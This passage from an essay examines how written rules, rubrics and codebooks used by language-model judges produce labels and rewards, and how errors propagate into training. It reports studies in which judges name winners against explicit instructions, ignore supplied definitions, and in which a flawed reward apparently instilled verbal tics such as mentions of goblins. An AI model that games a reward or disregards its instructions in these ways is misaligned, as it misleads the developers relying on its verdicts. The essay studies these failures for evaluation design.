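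Weights learned this way also reflect the raters' priorities. Harmlessness was among the qualities that contributed least to the predicted ratings, perhaps because few of the answers were harmful. A developer who used those weights on more dangerous requests could get a score that barely depends on safety.

### Which errors more votes can remove

Suppose a rule gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases, and each judge independently departs from the rule 10% of the time. If the judges vote yes or no and the majority decides, the result is wrong in the following percentages of all cases.

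| Judges | Application errors | Specification errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.50 | 4.50 | 14.00 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 4.86 | 7.52 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 4.96 | 5.77 |
| Very many | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Taking a majority vote among several judges nearly eliminates application errors, provided that these errors are independent across judges. But it makes specification errors slightly more common, because a single judge that misreads a bad rule sometimes gets the right answer by accident, and the vote removes those accidents too.

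A label model can make this worse, because it estimates accuracy from agreement. For example, suppose a "yes" to the question "Are Person 1 and Person 2 family members?" counts as evidence that two people are not married. Judges that read the question correctly will all answer "yes" for a husband and wife. A judge that guesses what the author meant and answers "no" will get less weight because it disagrees with the others. The label model is estimating the answer to the question as written, which here differs from the answer the author wants.

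Voting can correct a specification error only if some of the votes come from a different rule. In the marriage task, other labeling functions use other clues, and together they can outvote the family question. The same could work for a constitution if several principles, preferably by different authors, applied to each pair of responses. Voting would still fail wherever all the authors had overlooked the same thing.

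Expert labels help in a more limited way. If five independent judges with 90% accuracy agree, a label model gives their verdict a probability above 99.99%. In the example above, such a verdict would be right only 95% of the time, and calibrating against the expert's labels would lower the probability to 95%. But the votes are the same whether the rule is right or wrong, so no set of weights can identify the wrong 5%. Someone who knows the rule's purpose has to read the cases to find the errors.

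## How much expert effort a written rule saves

Reading cases to find a rule's errors takes expert time, and so do writing and revising the rule. Leverage is a measure that counts all of this time:

leverage = usable judgments / expert hours spent writing, testing and revising the rule

A written rule saves expert effort if it yields more usable judgments per hour of the expert's time than labeling by hand. A judgment is usable if the expert would accept it on seeing the case. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys chose the better of two legal documents. The median choice took 1.92 minutes, a rate of about 31 choices an hour.

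### Why simple ratios overstate the saving

A language model used the 16 principles of Anthropic's 2022 constitution to decide 182,831 comparisons, about 11,400 per principle. At the attorneys' pace, the same comparisons would have taken about 5,850 hours, or three years of full-time work, but this doesn't show that the principles replaced that much work.

However, the ratio of 11,400 is calculated per principle, not per hour of expert work. A sentence takes minutes to write, but Bai and colleagues also rewrote principles after seeing the assistant misbehave, and they don't report how long this took. Testing also takes time, and Mu and colleagues hand-labeled 518 responses to tune their grader's prompts.

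The ratio also counts every verdict, whether right or wrong. A developer could double it by running the judge on twice as many pairs, without adding anything to the principles. All the verdicts under one principle share its faults, so 11,400 of them provide less information than 11,400 independent judgments. Labeling everything by hand is not always the right comparison either, since Zhu and colleagues found that a few dozen clean labels could replace a whole set of labeling functions.

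### Counting all the hours

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account. Canvas Medical, which makes software that turns recordings of medical appointments into notes, paid 20 clinicians to write rubrics for 823 cases. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote weighted criteria. A language model scored each of the two notes three times against these criteria. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

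The clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics. Slightly more than half were accepted, and the final set used 1,646, two per case. The work took 919 hours. Shah and colleagues divide this by all the accepted rubrics and get 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Dividing by only the rubrics in the final set gives 33.5 minutes and $56 each.

How much expert effort the rubrics save depends on how often they are reused. Each version of the software wrote ten notes per case, so applying the clinicians' rubrics produced 16,460 judgments per version. After one version, that was only 18 judgments per expert hour, which a clinician might match by hand. After seven versions, the total was 125 judgments per expert hour, and each further version adds more judgments without taking any of the clinicians' time.

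The number of usable judgments is harder to determine. The test covered only two notes that the author had just compared, and another clinician might not accept the result. When two clinicians' rubrics ranked the same ten notes, the median Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the software version.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote a rubric for each case for about two cents. On the first four versions, its rankings agreed with the clinicians' rankings less than the clinicians agreed with each other. On the last three, the two levels of agreement were about equal, mainly because the clinicians agreed with each other less once the notes had improved and differed less in quality. Shah and colleagues partly credit better rubrics from the model, but o3 apparently wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics can't have improved between versions.

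### Letting disagreement choose the cases

A codebook defines a set of labels and the rules for applying them. It takes longer to get right than a rubric written for one case, which can be reused only on that case, but it can cover any number of cases. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could use disagreements between language models to find the parts of a codebook that need work.

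Two mathematics educators had spent six months on a codebook of 29 tutoring moves, such as giving a hint. Each week they labeled new transcripts separately, settled their disagreements and revised the definitions. He and colleagues took the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 utterances by tutors. They measured disagreement on each utterance by vote entropy:

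D = −Σ p·log₂(p) / log₂(6)

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label. D is 0 when all six models agree, 0.39 when they split three to three, and 1 when each chooses a different label. Averaging D over the utterances on which models chose a label shows how much disagreement that label causes.

The experts then helped to revise the codebook in three ways. Each time they worked from 12 labels, some with high disagreement and some with low:

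- Verifying: GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed new wording based on the contested cases, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited it.
- Answering questions: the model turned the disagreements into 36 questions per expert, for example about how to tell two similar moves apart, and rewrote the codebook from the answers.
- Labeling with reasons: each expert labeled 60 contested utterances and explained every choice, without seeing the models' votes. The model rewrote the codebook from the labels and explanations.

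For the labeling task, the software selected ten utterances per label. It favored those that introduced new rival labels and broke ties by vote entropy.

Finally, the six models applied each codebook to 4,032 other utterances whose labels the experts had already agreed on. The table shows the accuracy of the models' combined votes and their F1 on the ten labels with the most disagreement.

| Codebook | Hours per expert | Accuracy (%) | F1, most disputed labels |
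|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4 | 0.295 |
| Rewritten by the model alone | 0 | 53.1 | 0.323 |
| Verifying (best version) | 0.9 | 53.7 | 0.346 |
| Answering questions (best version) | 3.0 | 60.5 | 0.526 |
| Labeling with reasons | 2.8 | 64.9 | 0.568 |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300, for the whole project | 57.8 | 0.429 |

The model gained nothing when it rewrote the codebook without the experts' help, probably because contested cases show where a boundary is unclear but not where the experts want it. Asking experts to check the model's guesses barely helped. Labeling with reasons worked best and took the least mental effort, which the experts rated at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 7 for answering questions. But they found the questions better at raising distinctions they had not considered.

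The recorded hours leave out most of the effort. Both experts had finished the six-month project before they began these tasks, so they already knew the distinctions they were explaining. If the best codebook labeled the original 6,595 utterances with 64.9% accuracy, it would produce about 4,280 correct labels for 5.6 expert hours, a leverage of 760 correct labels per expert hour. Including the roughly 600 hours the two experts spent on the project reduces the leverage to 7. During the project they agreed on 4,857 labels by hand, about 8 an hour, so the codebook would save no time on a batch of this size. It would save time on a much larger collection of transcripts, provided the user can tolerate about a third of the labels being wrong.

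The comparison between methods has weaknesses too. The experts always labeled with reasons last, so practice may have helped. No one tried the same exercise on randomly chosen utterances, so it's unclear how much the experts gained from seeing contested ones. The experts had also written their final codebook for people, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have improved it by rewriting it for models. But they had developed that codebook from the same utterances used in the test, which should have given it an advantage. He and colleagues studied only one project with two experts and acknowledge that the result may not generalize.

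### From a codebook to millions of labels

To show the scale a codebook can reach, He and colleagues cite *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which applied one to 3.3 million paragraphs of Chinese government policy. The researchers wanted to know whether each paragraph authorized something, prohibited it or left local officials room to interpret. Three experts trained for three months, coding about 500 paragraphs a week and refining the rules. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.67 to 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then labeled 6,000 paragraphs, 1,000 a week. At that rate, the 2.65 million paragraphs that the model labeled would have taken them 51 years.

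In this project, the experts had to supply thousands of labels as well as the written rules. On the first step, which separates prohibitions, other directives and text with no directive, GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.62 with the experts' labels with only a prompt. Adding three worked examples raised this to 0.69, and fine-tuning on 4,800 of the experts' labels raised it to 0.84. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do better from instructions alone.

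### Where comparisons beat criteria

Experts can't always express what they know as written criteria. In Shah and colleagues' study, clinicians found a patient's emotions among the hardest things to cover in a rubric. JudgmentBench offers the strongest evidence that written criteria can leave out much of an expert's judgment.

Yang and colleagues used 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a memo or analyzing a deposition, from a set compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", on six qualities, including precision and nuance. Then 51 attorneys judged the documents. On some tasks they scored each document with a rubric written by other legal experts, and on others they chose the better document in each pair.

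| Measure | Choosing between two documents | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order (%) | 66.9 | 54.2 |
| Median minutes per judgment | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment because they pool many attorneys' judgments on each task. About 17 attorneys judged each pair of quality levels. If each is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less because their scores barely favored the better documents. On about three-quarters of the comparisons for individual criteria, the better and worse documents received the same number of points.

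Length complicates the result because the document meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with a longer version, and attorneys judged those pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the excellent document would win 57% of the time at equal length, and length accounts for about 66% of its original advantage over chance. But longer legal documents may also contain more useful analysis, so part of the length effect could reflect real quality.

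Nagl (2026) raises two further objections in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers. First, the prompts moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and rubrics are designed to capture such differences. Second, nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Russell Yang, the study's first author, accepted in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026) that prompted differences may not resemble natural ones, and agreed that a full answer would require testing the best possible rubrics.

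Yang and colleagues have partly answered the first objection. When they mixed strong and weak qualities within each document, GPT-5.4 still put 58% of pairs in the intended order by comparing them, and 45% by scoring them with rubrics. They didn't repeat this test with attorneys. The objection to the rubrics still stands, so the study is better evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

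Even if comparisons are more accurate, a bare preference, as Nagl points out, gives no reasons that a student could learn from or contest. An attorney's choice also settles only one pair, whereas a developer can apply a rubric to new documents without the attorney. To extend the attorney's choices to new cases, the developer would have to train a reward model on those choices or work out a rule that explains them.

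### The price of a judgment and of a change of mind

Yang and colleagues valued the attorneys' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how they were recruited. This came to $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, although many worked without pay. Expert rubrics cost more. In *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, three experts worked in turn on the reference answer and criteria for each question, and each expert's work cost $44 to $74 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000, or $177 apiece. Nagl reports that each item in another legal benchmark, PLawBench, took about three expert hours.

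Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20 under a promotion guaranteed until at least November 21. The table applies these prices to a language model judge that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 200, and compares the cost with that of an attorney who takes 1.92 minutes.

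| Judge | One comparison | 182,831 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.0008 | $154 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.016 | $2,925 |
| Attorney at $125 an hour | $4 | $731,000 |
| Attorney at $1,000 an hour | $32 | $5.9 million |

A judge that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first would cost up to four times as much. A long rule also adds to the cost, because the judge reads it for every case. Anthropic charges less for text that its models have recently processed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the price is $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. At that rate, reading a 30,000-token constitution 182,831 times would cost about $1,100 instead of $22,000.

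Written rules save the most effort when experts change their minds. The tutoring experts never revisited labels they had already settled, even as their definitions changed, so their data set mixes judgments made under different versions of the codebook. Nagl explains that examiners in German law exams, by contrast, must hold every script to the same standard, so if they correct a rubric partway through, they have to regrade the earlier scripts on the changed criteria. With a language model as judge, a developer can edit the rule and run it again to relabel the earlier cases.

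Experts would still have to relabel the gold set, because it also reflects the old definition. At the attorneys' pace, relabeling 500 comparisons would take 16 hours, compared with 5,850 hours for all 182,831. The larger figure would fall if a developer could identify the affected cases and have only those relabeled.

Fine-tuning gives up part of this advantage. Sun and colleagues' model learned its categories from thousands of labels, so if the experts redefined a category, they would have to relabel the affected training examples and fine-tune the model again, not just edit the codebook. Similarly, an assistant trained on a judge's verdicts keeps what it learned from the old verdicts until the developer trains it again on new ones.

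## Whether the judge applies the rule as written

Editing a rule and rerunning the judge corrects earlier verdicts only if the judge applies the edited rule. A program always does, but a language model may use the usual meaning of a word such as "protest", learned from its training text, instead of the definition in the prompt.

The risk is clearest when two groups of experts define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example from political science. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding events in the news, does not count gatherings in support of a person or policy as protests. A judge that relied on its own idea of a protest would give the same answers under both definitions, and it would still agree with both groups about every march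 against a policy.

### Attaching each definition to a different label

On ordinary cases, a judge gives the same answer whether it uses the definition or the label's familiar meaning, so accuracy on those cases can't show which it used. Halterman and Keith test this by moving each definition to a different label. Suppose the definition of a riot appears under the label "assassination". Given a report of two crowds fighting, a judge that follows the codebook should answer "assassination", while one that relies on the labels' usual meanings will answer "riot".

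Mishra, Gupta and colleagues reported a larger version of this test in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026). They used hand-labeled news reports of US protests (8 categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 categories) and sentences from party manifestos (49 categories). For each data set, they shuffled the definitions among the labels ten times so that none kept its own label, then had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, classify 1,000 texts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer.

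| Texts | Followed the supplied definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

Mistral-7B did little better than picking labels at random, which would match the supplied definition about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time. It didn't consistently give the original labels either. On the reports from Pakistan, two-thirds of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original label, so the swap seems mostly to have disrupted its labeling.

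Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human labels and repeated the test. This separated accuracy (agreement with the experts' labels) from adherence (whether the verdicts follow the supplied rule). Accuracy under the normal codebook rose in all six combinations of model and data set. Under the shuffled codebooks, the models kept the original label 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often. Adherence fell by 3 to 4 points for both models on US protests, rose by 2 points for Llama on the manifestos, and did not reliably change in the other three combinations. Accuracy can rise without adherence because a model can learn which texts go with which labels without using the definitions.

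Labeled examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than definitions. When every definition had a new label but the examples kept their old ones, Mistral's F1 under the new codebook was about 0.02. Relabeling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. A developer who rewrites a definition but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore keep getting verdicts under the old rule.

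### Larger models and more natural tests

Mistral-7B is small by current standards, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B did somewhat better. On a sample of 200 texts per data set with one shuffle, Llama followed the supplied definition 24.5% of the time on both US protests and violence in Pakistan, but never on the manifestos. On all three data sets, it kept the original label more often than it followed the definition, in 45% to 57% of cases.

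*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), the closest test of 2026's leading models, had a very different result. It used 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. Following one new definition is easier than following a codebook that redefines dozens of words, so these scores may not carry over to codebooks.

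Definitions also helped less in real documents. When Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6-terra about commercial contracts, adding the contract's own definition of a term corrected 163 of 320 wrong answers but made 83 right answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the answer key. When two models checked the key for 20 of the contract questions, both supported it on only 13.

Newer models also did better in a similar test of judges. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with an incorrect one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept answers that match the incorrect reference. The table shows how often the judges graded correctly on science questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

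| Judge | Original reference (%) | Replaced reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Larger models were not consistently better in this study, but reasoning made a large difference to Qwen.

A second objection to the swap test is that nobody would really define a riot under the heading "assassination". A sensible person might assume a misprint in the codebook, and none of these studies tested how human coders would respond. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of a less artificial change. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified events in news reports. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. Yet reversing the order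 of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers, even though the definitions stayed the same and overall accuracy barely changed.

Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B labeled a sentence in favor of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook's entry for that category states, "This category excludes education."

However, models don't ignore definitions altogether. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, asked nine older models to find toxic comments, sometimes using a definition from a different data set. Narrow definitions, which covered only attacks on groups such as races or religions, led the models to flag a share of comments that was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. The broadest definition led them to flag a share that was 13 points too high.

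Correcting particular mistakes was harder. Adding definitions and examples fixed only 34.8% of the errors the models made when given just the task's name, and only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so a developer couldn't use it to detect a wrong definition.

These results suggest that the strongest current models usually follow a clearly stated definition, while cheaper models often don't. This matters because developers often use cheaper models as judges for large jobs. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to score responses during rubric training.

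### When the rule doesn't determine the verdict

A judge that follows every word of a rule may still have to add something to it. Suppose a rubric calls for answers that are complete and brief but doesn't specify which matters more. If answer A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for brevity, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9, the judge has to supply its own weights for the two criteria to choose the better answer.

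| Weight of completeness | Weight of brevity | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.62 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.74 | B |

The rubric permits both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner. A wins whenever completeness gets more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the weight. The author could settle this case without choosing exact weights, for instance by requiring completeness to count for at least 60%. If one answer were better on both criteria, it would win under any weighting.

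*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied what judges do when criteria conflict. In the first test, the judge received a list showing which of two responses had done better on each of five criteria, so it didn't have to read the responses. The instructions allowed it to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, it had to report that the case was undecided. The instructions also forbade counting which response had won more criteria.

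Six open models, with reasoning turned off, judged all the clear cases correctly but named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. In the 577 cases where a model chose the same response both times, it always chose the one that had won on more criteria, which the instructions forbade.

Reasoning nearly eliminated this problem. In a similar test, three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't recover a trade-off that the rule's author never stated. Pan and colleagues next gave GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 pairs of responses with conflicting strengths, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. Without any rule for trade-offs, it named one 176 times out of 400, and in 119 of those cases it didn't state the trade-off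 it had made. The output format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

Such a verdict is a specification error if the author would have chosen the other response. A principle that calls for the most helpful, honest and harmless response, as in the 2022 constitution, makes this error more likely because it doesn't specify how to weigh the three qualities. A rubric with published weights and a fixed formula makes the trade-off explicit, but a judge that reads all the criteria and gives one overall grade has to choose the weights itself.

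Stating the trade-off doesn't guarantee agreement with an expert, who may score the individual criteria differently. Pan and colleagues showed this with human ratings, without any language model. When they applied the same rule to each rater's scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, the result conflicted with that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases. The figure rose to 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other raters instead.

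### How much the wording of a criterion predicts

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on only the text of criteria from HealthBench and a benchmark for research questions. Without access to the responses, the classifier predicted better than chance whether the judge would mark a criterion as met. That should be hard to do if the judge compares each response with the criterion.

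Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the wording of the criteria, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, more answers will advise seeing a doctor than will give the correct starting dose of a drug. Predictability is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in the judge than it seems.

To rule out this explanation, Bagaria and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They first compared an answer written to meet a criterion with one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. They then kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

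These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the altered answers and criteria, and some may not have been true opposites. The judge also had only 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about stronger graders such as GPT-4.1, HealthBench's usual grader.

A judge's decision on one criterion can also change depending on which others it evaluates at the same time, even when the response is the same (*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, 2026). This finding supports Rao and Callison-Burch's advice to judge each criterion separately.

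### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a judge disagrees with an expert's label, the judge isn't always at fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a codebook audit that starts with the categories where a model does worst. A researcher reads five to ten of the disputed cases and assigns each to one of four causes:

- The rule is clear and the model misapplied it.
- The rule is unclear or contradicts itself, and better wording would fix it.
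- The expert's label conflicts with the rule, or similar cases have different labels.
- The rule doesn't cover the case, and someone has to make a new decision about what the category means.

Only the second cause justifies rewording the rule. Tai and Li tried the audit on the codebook for violence in Pakistan, using Llama-3.3-70B. The model often labeled unexplained killings as assassinations when the experts chose "other". The definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but a note beneath it also covered any body found with bullet wounds. They added the targeting requirement to the note and clarified when to use "other". On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. F1 for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although they had not edited that entry.

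They did not reword the rule for another weak category because its labels were inconsistent. For reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants, the experts had sometimes recorded an attack on civilians and sometimes an attack on combatants, even when the reports were nearly identical. Rewording the rule to agree more often with those labels would not have improved the rule.

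A second codebook covers how European politicians claim credit for decisions. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably learned distinctions that the document leaves out, and a language model given only the document would lack them too.

The best wording can also depend on the model. Tai and Li wrote one edit to fix Gemma-4-31B's errors. It raised that model's F1 on the relevant category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. A developer who switches judges therefore can't assume that an edit tested on the old judge will help the new one.

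Unclear rules and texts may account for much of the disagreement between models and people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies. They and 13 language models labeled the same texts with the same codebooks. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided people, and clarifying one vague codebook increased agreement among both groups.

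These results are good evidence that recent models can label ordinary political texts about as consistently as careful people. They don't show that the models or the people followed the written definitions, because both may share the same everyday understanding of a concept. Labels based on the definition would differ from labels based on that understanding only when an expert's definition departed from everyday usage, or when the expert changed it.

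Suppose an expert narrows a definition and the change reverses the correct verdict in 4% of cases. If the judge was perfect under the old definition and ignores the edit, it will still agree with the expert 96% of the time. A gold set of 500 random cases would contain only about 20 that the edit affects, so a developer who looks only at the overall score could easily miss the failure. The developer has to compare the judge's verdicts on those 20 cases before and after the edit. If the verdicts haven't changed, the developer may need to replace the examples in the prompt, fine-tune the judge on new labels or choose a different model.

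## How one bad principle spreads through a dataset

Whether a judge that is right 96% of the time is good enough to label training data depends on how its errors are distributed. A model can learn the right answer from labels with many scattered mistakes, but if most of the labels for one kind of case are wrong, it will learn the wrong answer for that kind.

### A million judgments

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vague rubric can spread an error through a dataset. A judge told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return an item, although the shop allows only 30 days for electronics. The judge is likely to repeat the mistake whenever customers ask about a shop's rules.

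Suppose a language model uses principle B, which has this fault, to decide a million comparisons between two responses. Questions about shop policies make up 5% of the comparisons, and the model picks the wrong response in 80% of those. It picks the right response in all the others. Rater A picks the wrong response in 10% of all comparisons, and these errors are random.

| | Rater A | Principle B |
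|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Accuracy on a gold set of random cases | 90% | 96% |
| Wrong labels among the 50,000 policy questions | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Best-fitting score gap on policy questions | 2.20 in favor of the right response | 1.39 in favor of the wrong one |
| Errors of an ideal trained model on a million new cases | 0 | 50,000 |

Each score gap is the log-odds that a label favors the right response. Rater A's errors shrink the gap but leave the right response ahead on every kind of question. Even with only ten examples of one kind, the chance that at least half of A's labels are wrong is about 0.16%. Principle B's errors reverse the gap on policy questions, and more examples labeled by B only increase the model's confidence in the wrong response.

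Training therefore removes A's errors and adds to B's. The model trained on B's labels also gets wrong the one policy question in five that B judged correctly, so 40,000 errors become 50,000. Real models fall short of this ideal because they can memorize individual wrong labels. They also have to recognize policy questions as a separate kind of case. A model that couldn't would learn mostly from B's correct labels, so a model that is better at telling kinds of cases apart may reproduce B's fault more closely.

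### How well the arithmetic holds in training

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) describes training neural networks to read handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. The networks still learned the digits, even when the wrong labels favored particular digits, as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives a theoretical guarantee for the simpler case of symmetric noise, if the network meets a technical condition.

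Reinforcement learning can also tolerate a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of mistakes in automatically computed rewards. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, and random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

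A formula in their survey helps to explain why. If a checker's errors depend only on whether a response is right, they multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of wrong responses accepted) − (share of right responses rejected)

If A and B graded single responses with the same error rates as before, A's J would be 0.8 on every kind of question. B's J would average 0.92, but on policy questions it would be −0.6 (1 − 0.8 − 0.8). When J is negative, training pushes the model away from the right answers.

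Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in human-labeled data. Swapping 10% of the pairs at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed it. A badly worded principle is most likely to decide the outcome in these same close calls.

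A smaller number of errors can do more damage than a larger one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. The models improved, then stalled. The researchers then halved the range and put it entirely above or below the correct answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because its errors all pushed their guesses in the same direction.

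Some systematic errors do less harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in the ratings barely affected a reward model, while random ratings gradually degraded it. A rater who gives every response an extra point still ranks the responses correctly. Errors that reject good answers can also be mild. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model picked up the unwanted habit of answering in Chinese, but its accuracy recovered and its arithmetic went on improving.

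### What can contain a bad labeling function

Suppose an expert makes B's mistake in a labeling function that votes only on policy questions and is wrong on 80% of them. Its coverage is 5%, so its votes don't affect the other 950,000 labels. If two other functions also vote on policy questions, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the bad function disagrees with each of them 68% of the time. The developer can see this disagreement without expert labels. A label model fitted to these votes gives the bad function a weight of −1.39, which reverses its votes.

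These protections work only when the mistake accounts for most of the function's votes. A function that votes on all million cases and makes the same 40,000 errors is 96% accurate overall. A label model that estimates one accuracy per function gives it a weight of 3.18. The two functions with 80% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.77, so the bad function outvotes them on policy questions even when both are right.

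Disagreement also can't reveal a bad function where no other function votes, and conflicts were rare in the 2016 data programming tasks. If the other functions are near-copies of the bad one, their agreement with it raises its estimated accuracy. The classifier trained at the end can also repeat a function's mistakes on examples the function didn't label.

A principle often has none of these protections. The judge applies it to every case, has to choose a response, and may give the only verdict. Adding judges doesn't correct a bad principle, and Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges amount to only about two independent votes.

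Drawing principles at random from Anthropic's 2022 constitution gave some protection against a bad one, because each of the 16 principles decided only about a sixteenth of the labels. Suppose that 15 principles favor the right response to policy questions 90% of the time and the other one does so 20% of the time. About 86% of the labels are then right, and the preference model still learns the right answer.

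The protection is weaker when the other principles don't favor either response. If 15 of 16 principles favor each response half the time and the last favors the one with a friendly phrase 90% of the time, that response wins 52.5% of the labels, a score gap of 0.10. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same mechanism in human labels, where a minority of shifted judgments can give one style of response a consistent advantage. Reinforcement learning can turn even a small advantage into a habit, as it may have done with the 2022 assistant's stock comforting phrases.

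### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces this to a reward used in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, and the company checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and those of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't look alarming.

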